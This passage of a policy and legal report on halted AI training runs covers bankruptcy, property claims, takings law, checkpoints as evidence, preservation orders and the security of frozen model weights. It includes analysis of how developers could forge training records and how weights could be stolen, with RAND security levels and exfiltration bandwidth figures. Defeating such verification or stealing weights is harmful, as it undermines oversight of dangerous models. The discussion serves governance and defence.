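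Bankruptcy could also put a dangerous model on the market, because a trustee's job is to raise money for creditors. In 2025 the bankrupt genetic testing company 23andMe sold its business, including its customers' DNA data, for $305 million. The court had appointed an ombudsman to examine the effect on customers' privacy, which bankruptcy law provides for when a sale involves personal data. There is no equivalent for dangerous technology. Export rules and other laws would still apply to the buyer, and the stay doesn't generally stop a regulator from enforcing safety rules, but somebody in government would have to notice the sale.

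### If the provider goes bankrupt

When a provider fails, the customer's main problem is getting its files out before the power is shut off. The provider's creditors have no claim on the customer's weights, but the machines holding them may belong to a landlord or serve as collateral for a loan. CoreWeave, for example, has borrowed billions of dollars against its accelerators. A US bankruptcy trustee may also reject the hosting contract, which leaves the customer with a claim for damages that may not be paid in full.

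When the British IT company 2e2 collapsed, its data centre customers still had the right to their data, but someone had to pay for the staff and power needed to return it. In February 2013 the administrators told customers that there was no money to keep the service running. They asked smaller customers for £4,000 each and larger ones for £40,000, and warned that returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks.

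Luxembourg has an unusually clear rule: since 2013, its Commercial Code has allowed someone who entrusted data to a company to reclaim it if the company goes bankrupt, as long as the data can be separated from everything else the company holds. Checkpoints in the customer's own storage account should easily meet that condition. The person reclaiming the data pays the costs. The rule applies more widely than Luxembourg's size suggests, because AWS's main European subsidiary is a Luxembourg company. However, AWS is unlikely to go bankrupt, and the smaller AI clouds that are more likely to fail are mostly based elsewhere.

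A customer with a clear right to the files may still be unable to use the model. If the customer's encryption keys are in the provider's key service, someone has to keep that service running too.

### Other claims on the files

Joint developers can have conflicting rights to the same checkpoint. If copyright applies, a co-owner under US law may generally use the work without asking the others but must share any profits from licensing it. Under UK law, a co-owner needs the others' consent to use it. Two companies that train a model together should therefore agree beforehand who gets the files after a halt. The provider will normally deal only with the company named on the account, even if a partner supplied most of the data or paid for most of the run.

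In American courts, someone holding disputed property can use a procedure called interpleader to ask the court who should get it. This would suit a provider with two customers demanding the same valuable checkpoint, because the provider wouldn't have to decide who is right. It would still have to store the files during the case.

Another developer may have a claim if the run began from its model. Many companies start with published weights and train them further, and the licence for the original weights may restrict what they can do with the result. A data licence can have similar conditions. For instance, a company that supplied medical records for one project might require the customer to destroy anything derived from them when the licence ends.

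Shareholders have the weakest position. They own part of the company, not its model, and in a bankruptcy they get paid last. A large investor may have negotiated the right to veto a sale of the weights or appoint a director, but it would use those rights against the customer, not the provider.

### When would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the US government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Whether it protects a halted developer depends on what the government does with the weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest that the government might have to compensate a developer for restricting the release of a model it had invested heavily in. They don't analyse this further, but older cases about pesticides, raisins and poultry help answer the question.

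| What the government does | Would it probably owe compensation? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a checkpoint as evidence | No | Officials disclose it or use it for something else |
| Freezes the model during an investigation | No | The freeze lasts for years or has little justification |
| Takes the model for its own use | Yes | The developer had agreed to this in advance |
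| Destroys a model that is an imminent danger | No | The model turns out to be harmless |

The developer first has to show that it has property the government could take. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property, after a pesticide maker objected to the government's use of test data it had submitted. A developer could therefore still have a claim even if its weights can't be copyrighted. But Monsanto had a good claim only for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality. It had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for data it submitted after the rules changed. If Congress passed a law allowing officials to seize dangerous models, developers that began training afterwards would have a weaker claim.

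A half-trained model is also hard to place in Mark and Scher's analysis of due process, the separate right to fair procedures. They think courts are unlikely to find that a developer has a protected interest in a model before it exists, although the money already spent could create an expectation. They recommend that regulations specify exactly when the developer's entitlement begins. A halted run has already produced weights, so the developer's claim to the checkpoint looks stronger than its claim to finish training.

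The developer's claim to compensation is strongest if the government takes the model outright. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers when it required them to hand over part of their crop. Taking the only copy of a model for a government laboratory looks similar. Copying the model is harder to classify, because the developer still has the original and the government would argue that it has taken nothing. The developer could reply that much of a secret's value lies in keeping others out, which was central to Monsanto's case.

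The government may owe nothing for property it seizes as evidence, even if the property loses its value. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors seized about $150,000 worth of prescription drugs that belonged to an innocent wholesaler and kept them until they expired. A federal appeals court held that the government owed the wholesaler nothing. A model can become obsolete about as quickly as a drug expires, so an investigator who takes the only checkpoint for a year could destroy most of its commercial value without the government paying for it.

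The government can also destroy dangerous property, often without compensating the owner. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to order cedar trees cut down, without paying for their value, because they carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards. Mark and Scher cite cases in which the government could act before giving the owner a hearing, including one about diseased food. They think courts would probably also let the government act first against a model that poses an imminent danger.

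That food case, *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), resembles a halted training run. City inspectors ordered a storage company to hand over 47 barrels of a customer's poultry so they could destroy it. The company argued that the poultry was frozen and could safely be kept until a hearing. The Court let the legislature decide whether to require a hearing first, but said that the owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the food had been fit to eat.

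A developer could make a stronger version of the company's argument, because storing a checkpoint costs about $320 a month and the file doesn't degrade. The government would find it hard to claim that an emergency required deletion when officials could have frozen the model. Its best answer is that someone might steal a frozen model, and that the theft would be irreversible.

Even a successful claim might pay much less than the developer expects, because just compensation normally means fair market value and half-trained models don't have much of a market. The developer would probably point to the $79 million cost of repeating the run, while the government could argue that the model is worth nothing because nobody may lawfully sell one this dangerous. Courts also rarely block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation later, so the Fifth Amendment is unlikely to save the weights themselves.

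It doesn't apply if the provider deletes the checkpoints on its own initiative. If AWS terminates a contract at an agency's request and then deletes the checkpoints, the customer would have to prove that the government effectively forced AWS to do it. The government could therefore pay nothing after an informal request, even though a formal order to destroy the same files might cost it millions.

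## Can checkpoints serve as evidence, and who may order them kept?

An investigator of a halted run will probably start with the provider's billing records, which show roughly how much computation the customer bought. The investigator can use the checkpoints to answer harder questions, such as what the model could do and whether the developer has told the truth about its training data. Someone has to keep the checkpoints until the investigator gets a warrant, but lawmakers wrote the powers to compel preservation mostly with emails and social media accounts in mind.

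### What a series of checkpoints shows

A series of checkpoints saved over several weeks is good evidence that a training run took place, because the weights change gradually from one file to the next. A single checkpoint proves only that somebody has a model. The provider's storage system normally records when the customer wrote each file, so an investigator can compare these dates with the billing records.

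The checkpoints also help to establish the size of the run. Engineers usually estimate it with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Active weights are the ones a model uses to process any single token. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion for each token, so training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An investigator who assumed that every weight was active would get nearly 10²⁶, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The number of active weights is in the model's configuration file. To calculate the number of training tokens, the investigator can multiply the count of updates, which is usually in the optimizer state, by the number of tokens per update, which is in the code or the logs.

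An investigator can load each checkpoint and test what the model could do at that stage. If an early checkpoint could already write working malware, a developer that had tested it would struggle to claim ignorance. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacked an ability, since a half-trained model may fail a test only because it hasn't learned to follow instructions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. A customer might use such a proof to answer a narrow question without handing over the model.

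### Checking the developer's account of the run

It is harder to work out which data went into a model. The modern work on this began with a proposal for arms control. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wanted governments to be able to check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model. The scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it, copies the piece of the model in its memory to storage, and computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code.
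2. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, consisting of the training data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors later read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the transcript behind each one.
4. On a cluster that both sides trust, they repeat the training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and see whether they get roughly the same weights.

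Catching the largest training runs would take few inspections. Shavit calculated that about 60 chip inspections a year at a company with 100,000 H100s would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations within 30 days.

A snapshot is useless to an inspector without the transcript, because it doesn't show how many other pieces the model has or what produced them. A dishonest developer could claim that the snapshot was just the random starting weights of a new run. Shavit therefore suggested making developers generate their starting weights from a known formula and commit to their data before training. The chip hardware still wasn't ready two years later, when *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reported that work on chips that could log their own memory was in its early stages.

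A provider that halts a run doesn't need the chip logs as much, because it already has the checkpoints and can stop the customer from rewriting them. But the customer could have written false files before the halt.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for catching this. The first relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define memorisation as

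M(d, W) = average loss on text the model has not seen − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. M jumps just after the model trains on *d* and then fades. An inspector can take 1% of the data that the developer claims to have used between two checkpoints and see whether the jump comes at the right time.

The second test repeats the training between two checkpoints, as in Shavit's scheme. Even an honest repeat won't match exactly, so they measure the error relative to how far the weights moved:

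error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

Here W₀ is the earlier checkpoint, W is the later one on file and Ŵ is the result of the repeat. An error near zero supports the developer's account.

They also propose calculating the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one bit of the data would then change the whole order, which would make it very hard to invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

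Choi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a model with 124 million weights, and also tested published models with up to a billion. The tests detected when a developer joined two different runs, invented checkpoints in between, or skipped some of the claimed data. Excluding the repeated training, they used about 1.3% as much computation as the original run. The memorisation test can't detect secret extra data, because the inspector doesn't know what to look for. Repeating part of the training can, but only if the inspector picks the right part, and it may still miss a small addition.

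Two other limits matter more for a halted run. The developer has to set up the data order before training, and one that never expected an inspection won't have done so. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. Reflection used about 70% of its accelerator-hours for reinforcement learning, so the method wouldn't cover most of a similar run.

### What newer work added

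*SciCheck* (2026) cites findings that a cheat can forge a training log that passes the original checks, using fewer resources than honest training. *SciCheck* combines the hashes of all the checkpoints from one pass through the data into a single hash, then keeps only the parts of the run it selects for checking. This saves little storage for a large language model, whose training may go through the data only about once.

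In *OVIG* (2026), the company training the model commits to its record of the run before anyone chooses which parts to check. Repeating part of the run may require the optimizer state as well as the weights, so an investigator who keeps only the weights can test the model but may not be able to verify how it was trained.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the strongest results. Its software writes a signed record of every update, including compressed fingerprints of the weights and data, and repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. It detected nearly all data tampering large enough to matter, including the secret additions that Choi's memorisation test misses. For a model with 2 billion weights, it slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. That model is hundreds of times smaller than the ones at issue here, and the method assumes that the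 developer can't tamper with a small disguised program on its own machines. The software also has to run from the start, so it can't help with a customer who didn't install it.

For most halted runs, then, an investigator would have to repeat parts of the training. On the 20,000-accelerator cluster from the earlier example, repeating one 30-minute interval costs about $27,400. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals, checking ten at random would cost about $274,000 and have a 65% chance of including at least one falsified interval. Checking 30 would cost about $820,000 and raise the chance to 96%. The investigator would need the checkpoints from the start and end of each interval, which is a good reason to keep the whole series and not just the latest file.

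### What a checkpoint cannot show by itself

| Question | What the checkpoints contribute | What else the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did a run take place? | Weights that change gradually over time | Usage and storage records |
| How large was it? | The number of weights and usually of updates | The configuration and the tokens per update |
| Did it use a particular dataset? | Signs that the model memorised it | A copy of the suspected data |
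| Did it use anything else? | Very little | The full dataset, the code and a similar cluster |
| What could the model do? | A direct test at each stage | Software to run it, and perhaps more training |
| What was the model for? | Hints from its abilities | Messages, reward code and witnesses |

A failed attempt to reproduce a checkpoint may not prove anything. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) does not treat a hash mismatch as evidence of tampering, because even honest repeats differ slightly. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trace some of the differences to the way the same chips schedule their work. Investigators therefore have to argue for how close a match must be, and the defence can hire its own expert to dispute that.

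They also need similar chips. An interviewee in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimated that imitating AI chips in software would cost around 10,000 times the normal amount. The provider may own the only suitable machines, which is awkward if it is also a party to the dispute.

The people who worked on a model may provide better evidence of its purpose than its files do. The same report counts 529 named contributors to Llama 3 and 287 to GPT-4. It would be hard to keep that many people from revealing a run's purpose, though a small team could keep it secret more easily.

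### Making a copy that stands up in court

The provider should first block deletion, switch off automatic clean-up and list every file with its size and date. It should then hash each shard and the list itself. At about 1.5 GB per second, one processor core can hash 14 TB in a few hours, or many machines can share the work and finish in a few minutes.

An independent timestamping service can sign the hash of the list, which proves that the list existed when it was signed. The provider then copies the files to storage that nobody can overwrite, checks the hashes again and logs everyone who opens the copy. The custody record should name the person who made each transfer and give the time and reason. The same package should include the code, configuration, logs, data order and software image, and the dataset if the provider has it.

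Verifying that a copy of a checkpoint is exact is much easier than verifying the training, because exact copies of a file always have the same hash. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify a digital copy in writing by comparing hashes, so the provider's engineer often won't have to testify. A gap in the custody record usually makes evidence less persuasive but not inadmissible.

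The provider should also send the list of hashes to the customer immediately, unless an investigator has a good reason for secrecy. A provider that halted a run for misuse has a motive to prove it was right, so the customer may accuse it of changing the files. If both sides have the hashes from day 0, they can easily settle this argument. The hashes can't show whether the customer altered the files before the halt. They work on encrypted files too, but a court can't examine the model until somebody produces the key. An American court can order a company to produce it, and companies have no privilege against self-incrimination.

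### The American preservation letter

The quickest preservation power in the United States is section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. Without a judge's approval, a government agency can send a provider a letter requiring it to preserve "records and other evidence in its possession" while the agency seeks a court order or other legal process. The provider must keep the material for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again.

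The Stored Communications Act very likely covers most compute providers. It applies to a "remote computing service", meaning one that offers computer storage or processing to the public. AWS and CoreWeave clearly do that, but a company that built a cluster for a single partner could argue that it doesn't serve the public.

It probably covers checkpoints too. The word "evidence" is broad, and the 1986 Act's disclosure rules extend to material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. A checkpoint fits that description well, since the provider's machines compute it from data and code the customer uploaded. Nobody seems to have tested this in court.

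In the government-request case from the AWS example, the checkpoint lost its contractual protection on day 0. If the agency sent a letter with its request, AWS would have to keep the files until day 90, or day 180 with a renewal. The agency doesn't have to send one, though, and the customer can't. A letter covers only what exists when it arrives, so it can't make the provider continue the run or save future checkpoints. An agency that wants the live state of the run has to send its letter before the machines stop.

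A provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow a disclosure order if the data is "unusually voluminous" or the order is too burdensome. The Act gives it no similar procedure for objecting to a preservation letter, even one covering hundreds of checkpoints.

Two other sections of the U.S. Code strengthen these powers. *Backup preservation* (section 2704) allows a subpoena or court order to require the provider to make a backup copy within two business days, without telling the customer. The provider must then wait at least 14 days after the government notifies the customer before releasing the copy, which gives the customer time to object. Since 2018, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* has also required providers under American jurisdiction to preserve and disclose data they store abroad. A letter can therefore still cover a checkpoint that has been moved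 to a data centre in another country.

### Litigation holds

American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Lawyers call the instruction to stop deleting files a litigation hold. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can replace it. The judge can then order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party.

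A customer that expects a lawsuit can't preserve files it can't reach, but it can write to the provider at once and ask it to keep them. If the dispute is between the customer and somebody else, such as a songwriter, the provider usually has no duty to preserve the files until it receives a court order or subpoena.

The position changes if the provider itself halts the run. A provider that stops a $79 million project for suspected misuse should expect the customer to sue or begin arbitration, so it probably has to preserve the checkpoints from day 0. A contract that lets it delete them doesn't remove that duty. This duty may be an American customer's best protection, but it works only if the customer makes clear early that it disputes the halt.

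Courts can also order preservation directly. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversation logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted them for a copyright case. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September. OpenAI was a party to the case, so the order only indirectly supports requiring an outside provider to keep a model.

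Getting a copy of a checkpoint is harder than getting an order to preserve it. The U.S. Code generally bars these services from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with no exception for civil subpoenas. If checkpoints count as contents, a private claimant has to demand them from the customer, who may then have to instruct the provider to release them.

It is also a crime to knowingly destroy files or other records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started yet, and the penalty is up to 20 years in prison. The law applies to both providers and customers, but prosecutors have to prove intent to obstruct, and an ordinary clean-up job wouldn't be enough to prove it.

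### The EU's preservation orders

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets a judge or prosecutor in one member state order a provider in another to preserve data for a criminal case. The provider must keep the data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30. If the authority confirms within that time that it has requested that the data be handed over, the provider must keep it for as long as the request takes. Serious violations can cost a provider up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

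The Regulation defines content as any digital data other than subscriber and traffic data, so it covers a checkpoint more clearly than the American statute does. The Regulation applies to services that store or process data for users if storage is a "defining component" of the service. Object storage plainly qualifies. A company that rents out only accelerators and temporary disks could argue that it doesn't, though that would matter little if the customer keeps its checkpoints with a storage company.

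More importantly, the Regulation applies only to criminal cases. Breaking the EU's AI Act is generally punished with administrative fines, so a regulator couldn't use a preservation order just because it suspected a developer of hiding a large run. The order also doesn't require a provider to decrypt anything.

| Power | Who can use it | Does it bind a compute provider? | How long does it last? |
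|---|---|---|---|
| US preservation letter | Federal, state and local agencies | Yes, if it serves the public | 90 days, plus 90 on request |
| US backup order | An agency with a subpoena or court order | Yes, if it serves the public | Until delivery or the end of any challenge |
| US litigation duty | Arises when a company expects a lawsuit | Only if it expects to be a party, or a court orders it | Until the dispute ends |
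| EU preservation order | A judge or prosecutor in a criminal case | Yes, if storage is a defining part of the service | 60 days, plus 30, or longer after a request for the data |

### Is compelled preservation a seizure?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the US government. Kerr (2021), in *The Fourth Amendment Limits of Internet Content Preservation*, argues that a preservation letter causes a seizure because the provider acts as the government's agent and takes away the account holder's control of the data. Kerr concludes that the government should ordinarily need probable cause from the start, but would still let investigators freeze an account while they draft a warrant application.

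Kerr mainly objects to the mass use of these letters without any particular suspicion. The ACLU's *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* describes investigators preserving tens or hundreds of thousands of accounts in case they need them later. It points out that the Constitution already allows a seizure without a warrant if there is probable cause and someone is likely to destroy the evidence in the meantime.

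Levy replies in *Preservation Letters and Fourth Amendment Seizures* that copying a file doesn't stop its owner from using it. Copying threatens the owner's privacy, Levy argues, but an unopened copy reveals nothing. A federal appeals court reached the same result in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), which involved Yahoo and Facebook accounts. The court spent only one paragraph on the question, according to RCFP, an American press-freedom group. Kerr called that part of the ruling "really, really bad" for civil liberties.

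Levy's reply seems right for an ordinary email account but much weaker for a halted run. Rosenow could still use his accounts after the companies copied them. A developer that has lost access to its only checkpoint can't use it, and if the government caused the lockout, it has interfered with the developer's property as well as its privacy. But if the provider halted the run over an unpaid bill, the customer loses very little from a later letter, because it already had no access, and it benefits if the files survive.

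The practical stakes are fairly low, because an agency that asks a provider to stop one particular run should already have specific reasons. If those reasons amount to probable cause, it can satisfy even Kerr's test by applying for a warrant promptly. An agency that had 200 developers' checkpoints preserved just in case would find that much harder to justify. Foreign developers may have no protection, since the Supreme Court has held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't cover searches of foreigners' property abroad when the owners lack substantial ties to the United States. It is less clear how that applies to a foreign company's files on American machines.

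### Encrypted data and providers as government agents

According to Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a provider that searches a customer's files for its own reasons, but it does apply if the provider acts as the government's agent. Courts have accepted fairly thin evidence of independent reasons. In one case, Facebook only had to state that it had its own business purpose for looking for images of child abuse. In another, a court held that Google wasn't an agent because the law required it to report such images if it found them, but not to search for them.

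Lu thinks a provider could similarly say that it was enforcing its own terms. That argument would be harder to make if a law required the provider to inspect training data, because the leading providers don't appear to do this now.

By the same reasoning, the order of events after a halt matters. A provider that discovers a breach, stops the run and copies the checkpoints before calling the police is probably acting for itself. One that makes the same copy because of a letter is doing what the law compels, which supports the first step of Kerr's argument. Even in the first case, officials may need a warrant to look further than the provider did. Lu notes that appeals courts disagree about whether officials can open a file that software flagged but no employee viewed. An automated alarm about a training run could raise the same problem.

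Customers also have to show that they could reasonably expect privacy. Lu argues that encryption supports that expectation, much as a lock on a briefcase does. Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which doesn't stop the police from reading a letter they can translate. Lu replies that nobody can work out a good encryption key from general knowledge, and that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital data.

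A cloud contract can weaken the customer's claim to privacy. One court held that a Microsoft user had consented to a search by accepting terms that let Microsoft examine files to enforce its rules, while another held that customers kept their privacy even though their internet company had a right of access. CoreWeave's broad public terms look more like those in the first case, while AWS's narrower terms favour the customer. Usage records such as accelerator-hours are probably unprotected under either contract, because the provider collects them for its own business.

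Lu's First Amendment argument is about forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and a company that promises privacy would have to write code that contradicts its promise. Critics reply that such code is purely functional and doesn't express anything. When the FBI wanted Apple to unlock an iPhone in 2016, the government also argued that an order about one device was too narrow to threaten free speech. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never decided.

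None of this is much of an obstacle to preservation, because a provider can copy and hash an encrypted checkpoint without reading it or writing new decryption software. An agency should therefore have the files preserved first and argue about access afterwards.

### Who pays: the Megaupload servers

The closest precedent for a long and expensive hold is the Megaupload case. In January 2012, American prosecutors charged the file-sharing company with mass copyright infringement, took its website offline and had its assets frozen. Megaupload stored about 25 petabytes of its users' files on more than 1,000 servers rented from Carpathia, a hosting company in Virginia. Prosecutors copied some of the data under search warrants. Within about ten days of the shutdown, they announced that they had finished with the servers and the hosting companies could begin deleting the files.

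Carpathia didn't dare to delete the files, because other people wanted them, but its customer could no longer pay. In March it told the court that keeping the servers was costing $9,000 a day. Everyone had a different answer:

- Carpathia wanted somebody to take over the servers or pay for them, or else permission to delete the data after users had had a chance to retrieve it.
- Prosecutors said that they had the evidence they needed and shouldn't have to pay. They also opposed letting Megaupload buy the servers.
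- Megaupload wanted the data for its defence and asked to pay for it out of its frozen money.
- The film studios wanted Carpathia to keep the data for possible lawsuits of their own, but didn't want Megaupload to get it back.
- Kyle Goodwin, who filmed school sports in Ohio, had lost his own copies in a disk failure and just wanted his videos.

Judge Liam O'Grady told the parties to negotiate, but they failed to agree. Carpathia moved the servers into storage, where they stayed for years. LeaseWeb, a Dutch host, kept hundreds of other Megaupload servers for about a year at its own expense and then wiped 630 of them. It said nobody had asked for the data, while Megaupload's founder, Kim Dotcom, said his lawyers had repeatedly asked LeaseWeb to keep it. A third host, Cogent, reported in 2016 that it could no longer read about half of the 16 drives that held its Megaupload data. More than a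 decade after the raid, the criminal case hadn't gone to trial.

A halted run could produce the same deadlock, with a lender, a copyright claimant and an agency in place of the studios and prosecutors. The law on payment is still largely unclear. American agencies must reimburse a provider's reasonable costs of finding and handing over data, but the rule doesn't clearly cover months of storage before anyone asks for a copy. Under the EU Regulation, reimbursement depends on the national law of the country that issued the order.

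Preservation costs much less, though, if everyone agrees to keep the files rather than the machines. At Carpathia's rate, storing a 14 TB checkpoint would cost about $5 a day. At AWS's list price, storing 100 checkpoints for the full 180 days of a renewed preservation letter would cost less than $200,000. Holding the 20,000-accelerator cluster as evidence would cost $1.3 million a day.

The prosecutors' early release of the servers is the more troubling part of the precedent, because they had chosen what to copy before the defence had seen the data. An agency could likewise take the one checkpoint that looks dangerous from a training run and let the provider delete the rest, including earlier ones that might show when the dangerous ability appeared and whether the developer tried to remove it. The developer would have little recourse against the agency, because under *Arizona v. Youngblood*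 (1988), police who fail to preserve potentially useful evidence violate a defendant's right to due process only if they acted in bad faith.

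## How risky is it to keep frozen weights, and who should hold them?

Preserving a checkpoint for investigators also leaves it open to theft. During a run, the customer has a strong incentive to guard its model. After a halt, the customer may no longer be able to, and another party won't necessarily take over.

### Why an idle model can be less safe

The customer's security staff know who normally opens the checkpoints, and from which machines. When the provider suspends the account, they can no longer see the files or the access logs. The provider still has logs, but its security team watches the whole platform and may not know what counts as unusual for one customer. Automatic alerts may still go to a mailbox that nobody at the customer can open.

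Keys and accounts also go unattended. If an employee leaves, a locked-out customer can't withdraw that person's permissions, so the former employee keeps access to the model. A failing customer may lay off the only people who know where the keys are and so lose its own access.

The provider's staff gain practical control of the weights during a freeze, because somebody has to override the customer's permissions to impose it. Engineers, lawyers and investigators may all want access to copy or examine the files, and each extra copy has to be guarded. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, includes additional, less secure copies among 38 ways that attackers could reach model weights.

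A well-run freeze allows tighter isolation, though. A model in use has to answer requests over a network, but nobody needs to query a frozen model, so the custodian can disconnect the storage completely. That also prevents distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A freeze is dangerous if it only locks the customer out and leaves everything else as it was.

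### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND didn't consider halted runs, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures | What changes in a freeze |
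|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login | The customer can't update permissions |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Few, monitored copies and security staff always available | The customer's staff can't respond |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Continuous monitoring, approval by several people for sensitive access | The provider's staff become the main insiders |
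| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Isolation is easier because nobody uses the model |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone | Isolation is easier, but the facility has to exist already |

Many of these measures require ongoing work. At SL3, for example, people have to review sensitive access and check regularly for intruders. If the customer did that work before the halt, the security level falls when the work stops, even though the files and the building are the same.

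SL2 looks too low for a frozen frontier model. RAND leaves insiders out of its SL2 threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. After a halt, the provider's employees are closest to the files, so SL3 seems a sensible minimum.

The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought that weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unrealistic. They also disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data would interfere with legitimate use. Most objections to both measures don't apply during a freeze, because nobody is working with the model. A custodian could give five people access and allow almost no data out.

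### How well do laboratories and data centres do?

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with some far behind. Weights were still sometimes on researchers' laptops. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3, although a few of Anthropic's measures came closer to SL4. Both are informed estimates, not audits. Outsiders can't easily check them, partly because companies have good reasons for secrecy. For instance, Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to avoid helping attackers.

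Nobody seems to think ordinary facilities can stop a determined state. RAND judged SL5 impossible in 2024, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice doesn't reach it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, finds that new data centres are not on track to resist advanced state attackers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes another study with a similar conclusion. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* set out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that would run trained models. A vault for frozen models should be simpler because it doesn't have to process queries, but a provider can't build one after a halt.

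IAPS points out that weights are unusually easy to defend because terabytes of data are hard to remove unnoticed. This advantage depends on limiting how fast data can leave. The 1.4 TB of compressed weights in the earlier K3 example would take about 19 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit line. At 10 megabits per second, they would take 13 days, long enough for an attentive custodian to notice.

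Responsibility for protecting weights is less clear than the technical standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the policies of 12 companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, cover weight security. Those policies mainly concern the companies' own models, so a customer probably can't rely on them after a halt. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards don't yet define weights and checkpoints as critical data. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), no US federal agency is responsible for leading the response to attacks on data centres.

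Anthropic (2026) has proposed federal definitions, based partly on state law, that count a developer's storage of a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk and theft of weights as a critical safety incident. This approach works while the developer controls the storage, but after a halt the developer may lose that control and be unable to carry out its duty.

The customer may not learn of a theft. IAPS notes that OpenAI didn't tell the authorities about a 2023 breach because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. A provider could make a similar judgement about a customer's model. Any custody agreement should require the custodian to tell the customer about any suspected breach, or to tell the court if secrecy is necessary.

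### Documented leaks

RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

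The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. It presumably doesn't count leaks by authorised recipients as theft. The claim still seems slightly too strong, because intruders broke into NovelAI, a small company, in October 2022, and its image-generation model circulated online soon afterwards. No comparable theft of a frontier language model is publicly known. This is only weakly reassuring, because many national security experts told RAND that most of the state attacks they knew about had never become public.

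More recent incidents involved access to models rather than removal of their weights. In April 2026, outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The July attack on Hugging Face compromised its infrastructure, according to CNA's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026).

In the LLaMA, Mistral and Mythos cases, trouble came through people or companies the owner had given a copy or access to. That is a reason not to move a frozen checkpoint without good cause, since every new custodian has its own employees and contractors.

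### What would a thief get from an unfinished model?

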